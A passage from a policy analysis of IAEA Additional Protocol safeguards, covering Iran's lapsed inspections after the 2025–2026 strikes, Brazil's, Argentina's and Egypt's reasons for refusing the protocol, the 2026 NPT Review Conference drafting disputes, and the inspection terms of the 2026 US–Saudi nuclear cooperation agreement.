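| 28 February 2026 | The United States and Israel attacked again | The IAEA stopped all field verification |
| 1–3 June 2026 | Iran allowed another inspection at Bushehr | No access anywhere else |

Before the February attacks, inspectors had returned at least once to every undamaged plant except one that was in early construction and held no nuclear material. But Iran gave the IAEA no access to the damaged plants, and no written account of their condition or of the material that had been inside.

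That uranium was Iran's most sensitive material, and the IAEA normally aims to verify highly enriched uranium every month. Satellite images were a poor substitute for inspections. In early February 2026, IAEA analysts saw vehicles regularly going to the entrance of a tunnel complex at Isfahan that had held uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. They could not tell whether the drivers were clearing rubble, guarding the material or taking it away.

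Iran told the IAEA that month that attacks and continuing threats made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Grossi replied that Iran could not make its cooperation conditional on an end to what he called perceived threats. The safeguards agreement supports his position, since it has no provision allowing one side to suspend it. Iran's practical worry is still understandable, because an accurate report on where the enriched uranium was would help inspectors but, if it leaked, would also help anyone planning another air strike.

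### The position at the end of 2026

Iran had withdrawn inspectors' access in 2006 and 2021, but in February 2026 the IAEA itself stopped work when the war began. By early June, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), inspectors had returned to Bushehr, but Iran had provided no information about any of its other declared plants. On 10 June the IAEA's Board resolved, by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions, that Iran could not suspend or amend its safeguards agreement on its own.

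In June, the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, and Grossi expected inspections to go ahead, as Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported. But no inspections took place in the three months before the Board's September meeting, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026).

On 9 September, 15 months after finding Iran in non-compliance, the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report it to the Security Council. Russia and China, which can both veto sanctions, voted against, so the report added little pressure. The sanctions from the earlier resolutions had already returned in September 2025, under a clause of the deal that let its other members restore them. Iran considers that restoration void.

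Inspectors visited Bushehr once more from 12 to 15 September. The reactor there runs on Russian fuel enriched to about 4.5%, so the one plant open to them was among the least worrying in the country. In November the IAEA asked Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures" for the inspectors' return, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran answered that talks on monitoring could not go ahead under military threat. It also complained about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and asked the IAEA to protect the information it already held.

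At the Board's meeting that month, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said there was no technical obstacle to inspections, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed* (Murphy, 2026). Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, then ruled out visits to attacked or threatened sites as long as the IAEA would not condemn the strikes, Iranian state media reported in *Iran's nuclear chief* (Press TV, 2026). Grossi had told the Board on the first day of the 2025 attacks that nobody should attack nuclear facilities under any circumstances, but Iran wanted him to condemn the attackers. By the time Eslami spoke, nobody outside Iran had verified the stock of 60% uranium for about a year and a half.

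### Whether the protocol or the politics failed

Arguably, the protocol worked and governments wrecked it. Inspectors used it to expose undeclared work whose traces Iran had tried to remove. The United States left the nuclear deal first, and Iran kept applying the protocol for almost three years afterwards. A better-drafted protocol would not have stopped President Trump from restoring sanctions, or Israel and the United States from bombing plants that inspectors had been visiting.

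Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2006, as it was restarting enrichment, and again in February 2021, two months before it first enriched uranium to 60%. These were the moments when other governments most needed to know whether Iran had secret plants or spare centrifuges. Access given in exchange for sanctions relief is likely to disappear in a crisis over sanctions, which explains the timing. Inspectors who rely on such access will tend to have worse information when relations are bad.

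The years from 2021 to 2025 allow a rough comparison of revocable and binding access in the same country under the same sanctions. Iran withdrew the access it had a right to withdraw but largely kept up the inspections its safeguards agreement required. This is some evidence that ratifying the protocol would have helped. If the protocol had been in force, stopping in 2021 would have been a breach, and Iran would have had to weigh the consequences of another finding by the Board. It might have stopped anyway, since it dropped modified Code 3.1 despite the IAEA's view that the rule was binding, and faced few consequences at the time.

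Since June 2025 Iran has also withheld access that its binding safeguards agreement requires. Iran blames the attacks, and the timing partly supports this. Inspectors were still measuring its enriched uranium in the weeks before the bombing and have not seen it since. The collapse of ordinary inspections is therefore little evidence that provisional application is weak. It suggests that a legal duty can keep inspectors in a country through a long dispute over sanctions but probably not through a war.

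Iran let inspectors into undeclared places, where they found uranium. The Board used the results to find Iran in non-compliance, and Israel attacked the following day. Whether or not the finding caused the attack, other governments might conclude that granting access is risky. Yet South Korea eventually admitted its experiments and suffered little lasting harm, while Iran denied the work for years and kept offering explanations that inspectors could not confirm.

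President Masoud Pezeshkian said in September 2026 that Iran was willing to accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. Iran had bargained over the protocol in this way twice before, and it was now bargaining over inspections that its safeguards agreement had obliged it to accept since 1974.

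## Brazil, Argentina and Egypt: reasons for refusing

Brazil, Argentina and Egypt have never signed an Additional Protocol. All three belong to the NPT and have comprehensive safeguards agreements in force, so they break no rule by staying out. Iran, by contrast, granted the wider access and then withdrew it. Brazil and Argentina run power reactors and know how to enrich uranium, and Egypt is building its first nuclear power plant.

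### Two neighbours that inspect each other

Brazil and Argentina were once rivals, and each developed enrichment in secret. Argentina revealed its work in 1983 and Brazil in 1987. Neither belonged to the NPT at the time. In 1991 they renounced nuclear explosives and set up ABACC, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials, through which each country's inspectors check the other's plants. The Quadripartite Agreement between the two countries, ABACC and the IAEA added IAEA inspections from 1994. It now serves as both countries' comprehensive safeguards agreement.

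Brazil argues that ABACC is a substitute for the protocol, according to the *Hiroshima Report 2023* (Hiroshima for Global Peace, 2023). At the 2026 NPT Review Conference, it asked other governments to take account of arrangements that "already provide credible assurances" (Brazil, 2026). The argument has some merit, because an Argentine inspector in a Brazilian plant comes from the country that would have most to fear from a Brazilian bomb, and knows from Argentina's own programme what enrichment looks like.

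But ABACC checks the same declared material as the IAEA, under an agreement that follows the 1971 model. It receives no expanded declaration and has no right of complementary access. A second set of inspectors makes a theft of that material more likely to be detected, but neither set would learn of a plant that the government had not declared. Brazil's own evidence has the same limit, since its statement cites the IAEA's finding that nobody had diverted *declared* material. Brazil and Argentina both once hid enrichment work, so it is reasonable to ask about undeclared material too.

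The European Union also has a regional inspectorate, Euratom, yet all its member states have protocols in force. ABACC is a good reason to trust Brazil's and Argentina's accounts, but it does not replace the protocol. The two governments could make up much of the difference by giving ABACC rights similar to those in the protocol, but so far they have not.

### The screens at Resende

Brazil's navy designed the centrifuges for a plant at Resende, in Rio de Janeiro state, which makes fuel for power reactors. In early 2004, before the plant opened, Brazil put up panels that hid the machines from IAEA inspectors. Officials said that the centrifuges used magnetic bearings to reduce friction, and that a competitor could learn a lot from seeing them. Their explanation is plausible, because an expert can estimate a centrifuge's output from the length and width of its rotor. Some outside analysts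 suspected instead that Brazil was hiding designs or parts of foreign origin.

Brazil thought inspectors could do their job by measuring the uranium that went in and came out, but the IAEA wanted to see more. An operator can make highly enriched uranium with the same machines by reconnecting the pipes so that the gas passes through more centrifuges in turn. They could also add a hidden pipe to feed in unreported uranium or draw off the product. Inspectors therefore need a good view of the pipes and valves, and have much less need to see the rotors.

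That difference made a settlement possible. Inspectors visited in October 2004, and in November the two sides agreed that Brazil would keep the centrifuges covered but show more of the pipes, valves and connections around them. The plant formally opened in 2006.

Brazil had no protocol, so this dispute took place under the older agreement. Refusing the protocol had not kept inspectors away from the centrifuges, and the settlement closely resembled the managed access available under a protocol. Germany, the Netherlands and Japan accept the protocol even though companies there also have valuable centrifuge designs.

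Brazil has a better argument about its workshops. Under a protocol it would have to declare where it makes centrifuge parts, and inspectors could ask to go there if they had a question. Designs are easier to study in a workshop than in a finished plant, and Brazil would be relying on the IAEA's staff to keep what they saw confidential. That is a reason to negotiate hard over the conditions of a visit, but not to rule out visits altogether.

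### The submarine

Brazil is also developing a nuclear-powered submarine, which the NPT permits. Article 13 of the Quadripartite Agreement allows special procedures for nuclear material used in propulsion, since inspectors cannot make routine visits to a reactor on a submerged warship. Brazil has been negotiating these procedures with the IAEA and ABACC since 2022, and senior officials of both agencies have visited the relevant facilities. Brazil argues that the submarine poses no proliferation risk because it will carry conventional weapons and run on low-enriched uranium.

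Brazil's navy has an obvious reason to dislike the protocol, whose model text makes no exception for military sites. Australia plans to acquire nuclear-powered submarines and has had a protocol in force since 1997, but Brazil's navy has more secrets to protect. Brazil enriches uranium and is designing its own reactor, whereas Australia expects to receive sealed reactors from its partners and has promised not to enrich uranium.

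Brazil's greater independence also gives inspectors more to check. Once naval fuel leaves the ordinary inspection schedule, the IAEA has more need to know that there is no secret plant that could enrich it further. The submarine therefore seems a better reason for a carefully worded protocol than for an exemption from one.

### The weapon states' side of the bargain

Brazil's 2008 defence strategy ruled out accepting further restrictions until the weapon states had made progress towards the disarmament that the NPT commits them to negotiate. Brazil (2026) insisted that the disarmament commitments of 2000 and 2010 were "not historical footnotes". The weapon states also chose which parts of the protocol to apply to themselves, so they are urging others to accept more inspection than they accept themselves.

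Egypt, speaking for the Arab Group, cited Action 30 of the plan that NPT members adopted in 2010. Action 30 envisages that comprehensive agreements and protocols will apply to every country once nuclear weapons are gone. But it is mainly about inspections in the weapon states, and the plan does not tell other members to wait for disarmament, since Action 28 encourages them all to bring protocols into force as soon as possible.

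Other governments press for disarmament and still accept the protocol. Brazil and Egypt belong to the New Agenda Coalition, six countries that campaign for disarmament. The other four, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa, all have protocols in force. Hiroshima for Global Peace notes that South Africa supports universal adoption while still regarding the protocol as voluntary.

These examples show that a country can do both, but they do not answer the charge of unfairness, and the 2026 conference gave critics new grounds for complaint. Earlier drafts of its final document called for the weapon states to present progress reports in interactive sessions in every review cycle. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) describes how the last draft reduced this to "private" sessions in the next cycle only.

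Brazil and Egypt's complaint about unfairness is largely right, but it has no bearing on whether inspectors can find a hidden plant. There is also little sign that decades of refusal have brought disarmament closer.

### Egypt and Israel

Israel has never joined the NPT and neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons. Egypt's statement to the Review Conference, *بيان وفد جمهورية مصر العربية* (2026), argues that attempts to make the protocol compulsory put extra burdens on countries that keep their commitments, while countries outside the treaty bear no similar obligations. The statement does not promise that Egypt would sign the protocol if Israel joined the treaty, but Egyptian officials have linked the two for years.

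The protocol would make the imbalance more visible. Because the IAEA can use outside information, a tip from Israeli intelligence could lead inspectors to an Egyptian workshop, but no tip from Egypt could get them into Israel's reactor at Dimona. In its statement, Egypt objects to the use of information sources beyond those the agreements specify.

Egypt also complains that suppliers have made exceptions for countries outside the NPT. In the best-known case, the main nuclear exporters exempted India in 2008 from their usual requirement of comprehensive safeguards. To Egypt, this can look like rewarding a country with nuclear trade for staying out of the treaty while demanding more inspection of its members.

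Past disappointment also gives Egypt reason to keep the leverage it has left. In 1995 NPT members extended the treaty indefinitely and, as part of the same bargain, adopted a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons. Egypt gave up the leverage that a time-limited treaty had provided, and the zone still does not exist.

Other Arab governments have reached a different conclusion. Jordan and Kuwait have protocols in force, though Kuwait still demanded in its 2026 speech that Israel open all its plants to inspection, according to the United Nations' *(Main Committee II) Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty* (2026). The UAE (2025) calls the protocol "indispensable". Iraq, whose hidden programme led to the protocol, co-sponsored a 2025 paper urging all states to join.

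Inspectors also have reason to question Egypt, because the IAEA reported in 2005 that it had failed to declare some nuclear material and small experiments. Nobody has a good answer to Egypt's complaint about double standards, but its neighbours' choices suggest that a country can benefit from openness without waiting for Israel. Egypt's refusal makes more sense as a bargaining position than as a judgement about inspections.

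### The supplier rule of 2011

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which decides by consensus, sets common guidelines for nuclear exports. In 2011 its 46 members included Brazil and Argentina. That June it tightened its guidelines on selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. The buyer must be a member of the NPT in full compliance with it, and the IAEA's Board must not be considering a report from the agency that the buyer breached safeguards. The buyer must also meet conditions on export controls, security and safety.

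An earlier draft simply required the protocol. Brazil and Argentina objected, and either could have blocked the decision. The final text still calls for a comprehensive agreement and a protocol, but "pending this", a buyer may apply suitable safeguards agreements with the IAEA, including "a regional accounting and control arrangement for nuclear materials" that the Board has approved. Only ABACC and Euratom fit that description, and Euratom's members already have protocols, so the exception was for Brazil and Argentina.

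Both governments presented the wording as recognition that the Quadripartite Agreement is an alternative to the protocol. The words "pending this" suggest a temporary arrangement, but the text sets no deadline, so in practice the two governments can rely on it indefinitely. This was a diplomatic success, but it is weak evidence that ABACC can find undeclared nuclear work. Egypt, which is outside the group and has no regional inspectorate, cannot use the exception.

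Individual exporters can still be stricter. *Addressing "Vienna issues"* (2024), a paper by the Vienna Group of Ten, which includes Australia and Canada, urges all countries to require a protocol before agreeing to new nuclear supplies. Argentina may feel this pressure first. It hopes to conclude a new nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States before the end of 2026, according to NoticiasNet's *El Gobierno busca renovar su acuerdo nuclear con Estados Unidos* (2026). The United States is one of the governments that want every country to adopt a protocol.

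### A standard or an option

Diplomats spend so much time on the word "standard" because an exporter can reasonably demand the protocol if it is the normal level of inspection. Brazil holds that comprehensive safeguards agreements are the standard the NPT requires, and that adopting a protocol "cannot be treated as a condition for the exercise of Treaty rights".

Forty-seven governments and the European Union make the opposing case in the NPT Preparatory Committee working paper *Strengthening the International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards* (2025). They argue that the IAEA can fully achieve the aims of the NPT's article on safeguards only with both the safeguards agreement and the protocol, because the agreement alone gives inspectors effective tools mainly for declared material.

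The protocol is legally optional, as the states refusing it argue, and even its supporters accept that joining is a sovereign decision. But if "standard" means what inspectors need to judge a whole country, the working paper is also right, because the IAEA draws the broader conclusion only where a protocol is in effect.

The IAEA's General Conference, the yearly meeting of all its members, had found a compromise. It called the two instruments together the "enhanced verification standard" for a country that already has both, which left open what other countries should do. The 2026 Review Conference began with that wording and ended further from the European position. *International Safeguards at the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (soldierofthepen, 2026) compares the successive drafts.

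| Text | On joining | On the standard |
|---|---|---|
| General Conference resolution, 2022 | A "sovereign decision" | Agreement and protocol are the "enhanced verification standard" for a country with both |
| Working paper, 2025 | Every remaining country should join without delay | The two are the "current verification standard" under the NPT |
| First conference draft, 2026 | A "sovereign decision" | Same as the resolution |
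| Second revision | A "voluntary, sovereign decision" | Same as the resolution |
| Third and fourth revisions | A "voluntary, sovereign decision" | No mention |

The transcript in the United Nations' *Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation* (2026) shows that on 18 May Brazil proposed a single paragraph on the protocol that would open with its voluntary nature. Argentina backed the proposal, and Egypt, speaking for the Arab Group, also wanted to begin with the protocol's voluntary nature. Japan objected that the General Conference resolution did not contain the word "voluntary", and accused others of "cherry picking" from it. France and Australia thought the word redundant next to "sovereign".

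Japan's argument had some merit, since Brazil had cited the same resolutions two weeks earlier to support its view. But Japan and the EU were also selective, because the resolution does not call the protocol the standard for everyone.

France wanted to add that only the two instruments together allow the IAEA to draw the broader conclusion. Brazil and Egypt did not dispute that this was true, but they rejected the addition because its wording came from the IAEA's glossary, which member states had not agreed to.

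Saudi Arabia, Brazil, Argentina and Egypt also tried to remove language about undeclared material from the paragraph on comprehensive agreements. Egypt particularly disliked a sentence saying that these agreements gave only limited assurance about such material. Russia argued that the agreements had not originally provided for checks on undeclared activities at all. The objection to this language was the weakest part of the refusing countries' case, because inspectors had looked for undeclared material in South Africa and North Korea under comprehensive agreements alone, years before the protocol existed. Those searches had been hard, and the sentence Egypt wanted to delete described that difficulty fairly.

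The final revisions gave Brazil most of what it wanted, in a single paragraph that began with the "voluntary, sovereign decision" to join. In a smaller concession to Japan, they removed the phrase "in conformity with their national legislation" from the text encouraging countries to apply protocols provisionally before ratifying them. Japan feared the phrase would weaken inspectors' access.

The United States insisted that the document mention Iran's safeguards breaches and Iran refused, so on 22 May the conference president declined to put it forward for adoption. It was the third Review Conference in a row to end without an agreed outcome. In June the EU again told the IAEA's Board that the two instruments were the "current verification standard" (*EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)*, 2026). The last text that all NPT members have accepted on the protocol is still the 2010 action plan, which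 encourages countries to join the protocol but does not call it a standard.

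## The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia: inspection as a condition of nuclear trade

No treaty obliges a country to accept the Additional Protocol, but an exporter can refuse to sell nuclear technology to a country that has not accepted it. The United States is well placed to do this because American companies cannot sell another country reactors or nuclear fuel until the two governments have a "123 agreement", named after a section of the US Atomic Energy Act. The Act sets nine conditions for these agreements. One is that a buyer without nuclear weapons must have IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material. The protocol is not among the nine, but the United States has required it of partners since George W. Bush was president, as Menton notes in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard* (2026).

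The United Arab Emirates (UAE) accepted the protocol in 2009. Its neighbour Saudi Arabia resisted doing so, and on 22 July 2026 signed a 123 agreement that does not require the protocol.

### What the Emirates gave up and gained

In 2008 the UAE, which had no nuclear industry, published a policy in which it ruled out enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel at home and promised to conclude a protocol. Its 123 agreement of 2009 made the renunciation legally binding. The UAE signed its protocol the same year, as Middle East Eye notes, and brought it into force in December 2010. American officials came to call this combination the "gold standard". Of the 26 agreements the United States now has, Menton counts only two that meet it, those with the UAE and Taiwan.

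In return, the UAE got reactors. Ten days after the 123 agreement took effect in December 2009, it chose a South Korean consortium to build four at Barakah for about $20 billion. The design was based on an American one and used American parts, so even the Korean-led project needed US export approval. The fourth reactor began commercial operation in September 2024, and the plant can now supply about a quarter of the country's electricity.

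The UAE probably lost little through the renunciation, since most countries find it cheaper to buy enriched uranium than to make it. The UAE also needed to repair its reputation, because the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had shipped centrifuge parts through Dubai.

Emirati negotiators secured a promise, in a minute attached to the 2009 agreement, that the UAE's terms would be no less favourable than those the United States gives any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East. If another such state later gets better terms, the UAE can ask for the details and for talks on amending its own agreement. The United States must consult, but the UAE does not receive the better terms automatically.

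### Why Saudi Arabia held out

Saudi Arabia has resisted both the protocol and the renunciation since 2008, according to Arms Control Today's *Saudi Arabia's Gilded Nuclear Sweetheart Deal* (2026). In 2023 its energy minister said the country would develop the "entire nuclear fuel cycle", from uranium concentrate to finished fuel, partly for export. The commercial case looks weak, since a joint report by the IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency called some Saudi uranium deposits "severely uneconomic" to mine.

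Other governments worry that Saudi Arabia may want nuclear technology so that it can build weapons. In 2018 Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, Saudi Arabia would follow "as soon as possible". The Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington group, opposes the agreement but finds no evidence that Saudi Arabia has broken its NPT obligations.

Until recently, inspectors had little access in Saudi Arabia even under the older rules, because the country had a small quantities protocol, which suspends most inspection duties for states with little or no nuclear material. Saudi Arabia kept the protocol while an Argentine company built it a research reactor, and rescinded it in 2024 (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

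The US Congress had tried to make the protocol hard to drop. A defence law for the 2020 fiscal year restricted new 123 agreements with countries that had no protocol, unless the president first sent Congress a report justifying the exception. The Trump administration sent such a report in November 2025. Marco Rubio helped present the agreement to Congress as secretary of state. As a senator, he had co-written an unsuccessful bill that would have required Saudi Arabia to accept both the protocol and the renunciation.

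### A path to enrichment

The 30-year agreement sets out steps by which the United States could supply Saudi Arabia with enrichment technology, but does not oblige it to do so. The two governments would first spend two years jointly studying enrichment and conversion, the chemical step that precedes it. If they then agreed in writing, a plant in Saudi Arabia could enrich uranium up to 5%. After another study, the limit could rise to 20%.

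Enriching uranium to a 5% limit takes most of the work needed to reach the 90% that bomb designers want. In natural uranium there are about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. At 5% there are 19, at 20% there are four, and at 90% there is one for every nine atoms of uranium-235. A plant that makes reactor fuel has therefore already removed most of the uranium-238, and its operators could enrich the fuel to 90% with far fewer centrifuges than they would need if they started from natural uranium.

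Energy Secretary Chris Wright has said there is no near-term reason to bring enrichment to a country without a reactor. Menton also finds it hard to imagine the study recommending it soon. But *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that if the study does not support enrichment, Saudi Arabia will be free to pursue it alone or with another partner after ten years. The details may be in two side letters that remain confidential.

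### The substitute for the protocol

The two governments signed a bilateral safeguards agreement instead of the protocol, and IAEA inspectors would carry it out. Much of it resembles the protocol, including the notice periods, the 180-day deadline for the first declaration and the ten-year plan. The main difference, according to the Arms Control Association, which has reviewed the text, is that the extra measures apply only at "covered sites", the places where joint US–Saudi nuclear work happens.

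| Subject | Additional Protocol | US–Saudi bilateral safeguards agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Area | The whole country | Covered sites |
| Buildings | Every building on every nuclear site | Each building where joint nuclear work takes place |
| Uranium mines and mills | Declared, and open to visits | Apparently left out if Saudi Arabia runs them alone |
| Fuel-cycle research | Work the government funds, authorises or controls, wherever it is | Work at covered sites |
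| Manufacture of nuclear equipment | Every location that makes listed items | Manufacture related to the 123 agreement |
| Trade | Exports of listed items, and imports if the IAEA asks | Imports from the United States and exports of items under the agreement |
| Notice of a visit | 24 hours, or two hours if inspectors are already on the site | The same |
| Environmental sampling | Wherever inspectors have access | At covered sites |
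| Places the state has not declared | The IAEA can request access to any location to resolve a question | No apparent right of access |
| If a visit does not settle the question | The IAEA can pursue it at other locations | The two governments must consult the IAEA at once |

This is a real gain over Saudi Arabia's ordinary safeguards agreement at the covered sites, where all conversion, enrichment, fuel fabrication and reprocessing under the 123 agreement must take place. Inspectors could visit these sites at short notice to check whether the Saudi declaration was correct and complete, and could take environmental samples. That would make it much harder for a government to do there what Iraq did at Tuwaitha, where it hid enrichment and plutonium work in buildings beside the ones inspectors visited.

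Saudi Arabia also needs US consent before reprocessing spent fuel covered by the agreement. This protection is separate from inspection, though, and it works only for activities the United States knows about.

### What inspectors could not reach

The weakness is clearest in existing reports about Saudi Arabia. Journalists have reported that the country worked with China on a plant to turn uranium ore into concentrate, and that it has an undeclared nuclear site near al-Uyaynah. The administration told Congress in its assessment that Saudi Arabia denied the first report and declined to comment on the second.

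With a protocol in force, Saudi Arabia would have to declare any plant that processes ore, and the IAEA could request access to al-Uyaynah if the reports raised a question that the government did not resolve. Under the bilateral agreement, the IAEA apparently could not request access unless the site belonged to a joint project. Ordinary safeguards would not necessarily help either, because Iraq broke no reporting rule with its uranium plant at Al Qaim, which also made concentrate.

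If Saudi Arabia later built a centrifuge workshop with another country's help, the protocol would require it to declare the workshop before any uranium arrived. The bilateral agreement requires information only on manufacturing related to cooperation with the United States, so it probably would not cover the workshop. The IAEA could still ask for a special inspection, but Saudi Arabia could refuse, as North Korea did in 1993.

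Without a protocol, the IAEA also could not draw the broader conclusion about Saudi Arabia, even if the country complied perfectly with the bilateral agreement.

The breadth of coverage is still uncertain. Menton points out that the two governments have yet to define "covered sites", and that the public text does not make clear whether inspectors could go beyond them. Implementing arrangements could narrow the gap. But the text seems mainly intended to stop Saudi Arabia from diverting American-supplied material, and the administration's assessment describes the purpose in similar terms.

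### Whether the terms are good enough

Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, has defended the arrangement. He called the protocol the "ideal setup" but said the agency would have "very, very similar" powers for enrichment, conversion and reprocessing (Murphy, *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers, Grossi says*, 2026). In November he went further and called the inspection terms "very satisfactory" (Murphy, *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections*, 2026).

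Grossi is right about the plants the agreement covers. He has no power to make Saudi Arabia sign a protocol, so his realistic alternative may have been ordinary safeguards alone. But his comparison leaves out undeclared places, where the two agreements differ most.

The administration's case is partly commercial. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) promises exports, jobs and a partnership worth billions of dollars, and quotes Wright as saying the agreements uphold the "highest standards" of nonproliferation. In its earlier report to Congress, the administration argued that American "inaction and indecision" had helped competitors, according to the Associated Press. Saudi Arabia has long said it could turn to China or Russia instead. If it did, the United States would have no consent rights, and inspectors would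 not get the extra access.

This is the best argument for the agreement, and some specialists in weapons programmes take it seriously. According to JINSA, an American security institute, David Albright thinks cooperation that gives the United States real leverage over Saudi enrichment may be the least bad outcome. JINSA suspects he is too optimistic.

The threat to buy elsewhere is more convincing for reactors than for enrichment. *Saudi Nuclear Deal Raises Concern Over Diluted U.S. Nonproliferation Standards* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington, finds no public evidence that China or Russia offered Saudi Arabia enrichment or conversion technology. The Arms Control Association adds that Russia's state nuclear company prefers to sell fuel for the life of a reactor, which gives it a commercial reason not to help customers make their own. China and Russia also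 belong to the suppliers' group, whose non-binding 2011 guidelines call for a protocol before sales of enrichment technology. The United States could probably have offered reactors without a path to enrichment and faced little competition from suppliers willing to offer one.

The Arms Control Association's *Nonproliferation Risks of the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) objects mainly that inspectors would lack access to undeclared sites in a country that has threatened to seek the bomb, and that other buyers will ask for the same terms. It also doubts the promised commercial benefits. Supporters of the US–India nuclear agreement promised similar benefits, but no American company has sold India a reactor since that agreement was concluded in 2008.

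Brookings' *Approving the US-Saudi nuclear deal while reducing proliferation risks* (2026) supports the agreement conditionally. A Brookings paper from Joe Biden's presidency also favoured cooperation, as long as it did not make proliferation more likely. That position is easier to defend if the United States uses its later decisions to add inspections. The agreement as it stands leaves the risk from undeclared sites largely unaddressed.

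### Congress and entry into force

President Trump sent the agreement to Congress on 24 August 2026. Under the Atomic Energy Act, it takes effect after 90 days of continuous session unless Congress passes a joint resolution to block it. The president can veto that resolution, so in practice opponents of a 123 agreement need two-thirds of each chamber to override him.

Senators Jeff Merkley and Edward Markey introduced a resolution of disapproval on 15 October, as Krakoff announced in *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026). On 8 December the Senate voted 50 to 49 against taking it up, with three Republicans joining the Democrats, according to Al-Monitor's *Senate rejects bid to block US-Saudi nuclear deal* (2026). After the vote, the agreement was set to take effect on 14 December, Inquisitr reported in *Senate defeats Democratic bid to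 block Trump's Saudi nuclear deal, 50-49* (2026).

Even after that date, cooperation cannot begin until the IAEA's Board approves the bilateral safeguards agreement. Grossi said in September that he would present it to the Board once the details were final. Trump has insisted since July that Saudi Arabia join the Abraham Accords, under which the UAE and several other countries recognised Israel. The agreement contains no such condition, but White House officials still say cooperation depends on it, according to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026).

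The Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and the resolution's sponsors plan to return to the issue when the party takes control, as Zengerle reported in *US Senate narrowly rejects bid to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal* (2026). After approving nuclear cooperation with China, Congress made export licences depend on certification that China was meeting certain nonproliferation conditions. It could similarly make licences for Saudi Arabia depend on an Additional Protocol, though Trump could veto that law too.

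### When supplier pressure works

Nearly all countries that have a 123 agreement with the United States also have a protocol in force. FDD counts 51 with both and only two, Argentina and Brazil, with the agreement alone. (Wright seemed to claim the reverse at a press conference, that only two partners had accepted the protocol.) But one agreement with Euratom accounts for about half of the 51, and many of those countries supported the protocol anyway, so the count doesn't show how many joined under American pressure to get American technology.

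The UAE is a better test, though an easy one, because it wanted reactors soon, had no enrichment programme to protect, and had promised to adopt an Additional Protocol before the United States made the final agreement. The United States also had influence over the UAE's Korean supplier. Pressure seems to have turned a policy the UAE already favoured into commitments it could not easily drop.

Saudi Arabia wanted the option to enrich uranium, and after 18 years without American reactors it still refused the protocol. It also invited bids from Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies, which made waiting less risky. By 2026 the United States seems to have wanted the sale more than Saudi Arabia wanted to avoid further delay.

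The United States may have made things worse by combining the protocol with the gold standard. The protocol lets a country enrich uranium as long as it declares the work and admits inspectors, while the gold standard requires it to give up enrichment altogether, which is a much larger sacrifice. Jordan accepted a protocol, but its talks with the United States stalled because it would not renounce enrichment and reprocessing, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Vietnam got an agreement in 2014 without meeting the gold standard.

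This suggests that the United States could offer a country a possible path to enrichment in return for accepting the protocol. South Korea already has a protocol in force, and the United States is now discussing enrichment there. With Saudi Arabia, the United States conceded the possible path to enrichment and also dropped its demand for the protocol. Nobody outside the talks can know whether Saudi Arabia would have accepted the trade, but enrichment was probably the most valuable thing the United States had to offer.

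### When a supplier stops insisting

The UAE can now ask the United States for talks under the clause in its 2009 agreement. Its strongest case is on enrichment, where Saudi Arabia's terms are clearly more generous. The UAE's Additional Protocol is more secure because it is a binding agreement with the IAEA, and the UAE would remain subject to inspections even if the United States amended the 123 agreement. Once supplier pressure has brought a protocol into force, inspections can continue after that pressure ends.

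Countries that have not yet joined are more likely to change their behaviour. Argentina is seeking a new agreement with the United States and can now point to Saudi Arabia if American negotiators ask for a protocol. Iran has long objected to rules that apply to it and not to others, and the Arms Control Association expects it to use the Saudi terms in the same way. The United States could reasonably answer that the IAEA's Board has found Iran, but not Saudi Arabia, in breach of its safeguards agreement. It would be harder to explain to Argentina why it should accept more inspection than Saudi Arabia when it has a much longer nuclear record.

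Copying the Saudi arrangement would also work badly in many countries, because it depends on American companies being involved in most of what the buyer builds. Menton notes that the United States might not find such an arrangement sufficient in a country that also uses other suppliers. If each supplier wrote its own version, inspectors could have good access to an American plant, different rights at a Russian one and no extra access to anything the country built alone.

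The United States still has leverage over Saudi Arabia. It must license exports, and it must agree in writing before any enrichment begins under the agreement. A later administration could ask for the protocol in return for either approval. This leverage may not last long. If the reported ten-year term is accurate, Saudi Arabia could eventually build an enrichment plant without American help, and the bilateral agreement would probably not cover it.

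## All states together: who joined, why, and what access has found

Few governments had to bargain over the Additional Protocol as the UAE and Saudi Arabia did. Many of the states that joined have no reactors, including most of those that joined recently.

Rosenthal and colleagues counted 90 NPT members with a protocol in force in March 2009. Hibbs's *The Unspectacular Future of the IAEA Additional Protocol* (2012) put the figure at 115 three years later. An IAEA leaflet gives 141 for the end of March 2023, and the IAEA's 2025 report to its General Conference gives 144 for 30 June 2025. In June 2026 the European Union congratulated Guinea and Somalia on joining that year, and adding them brings the total to 146.

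| Date | Protocols in force | Average yearly increase since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| March 2009 | 90 | – |
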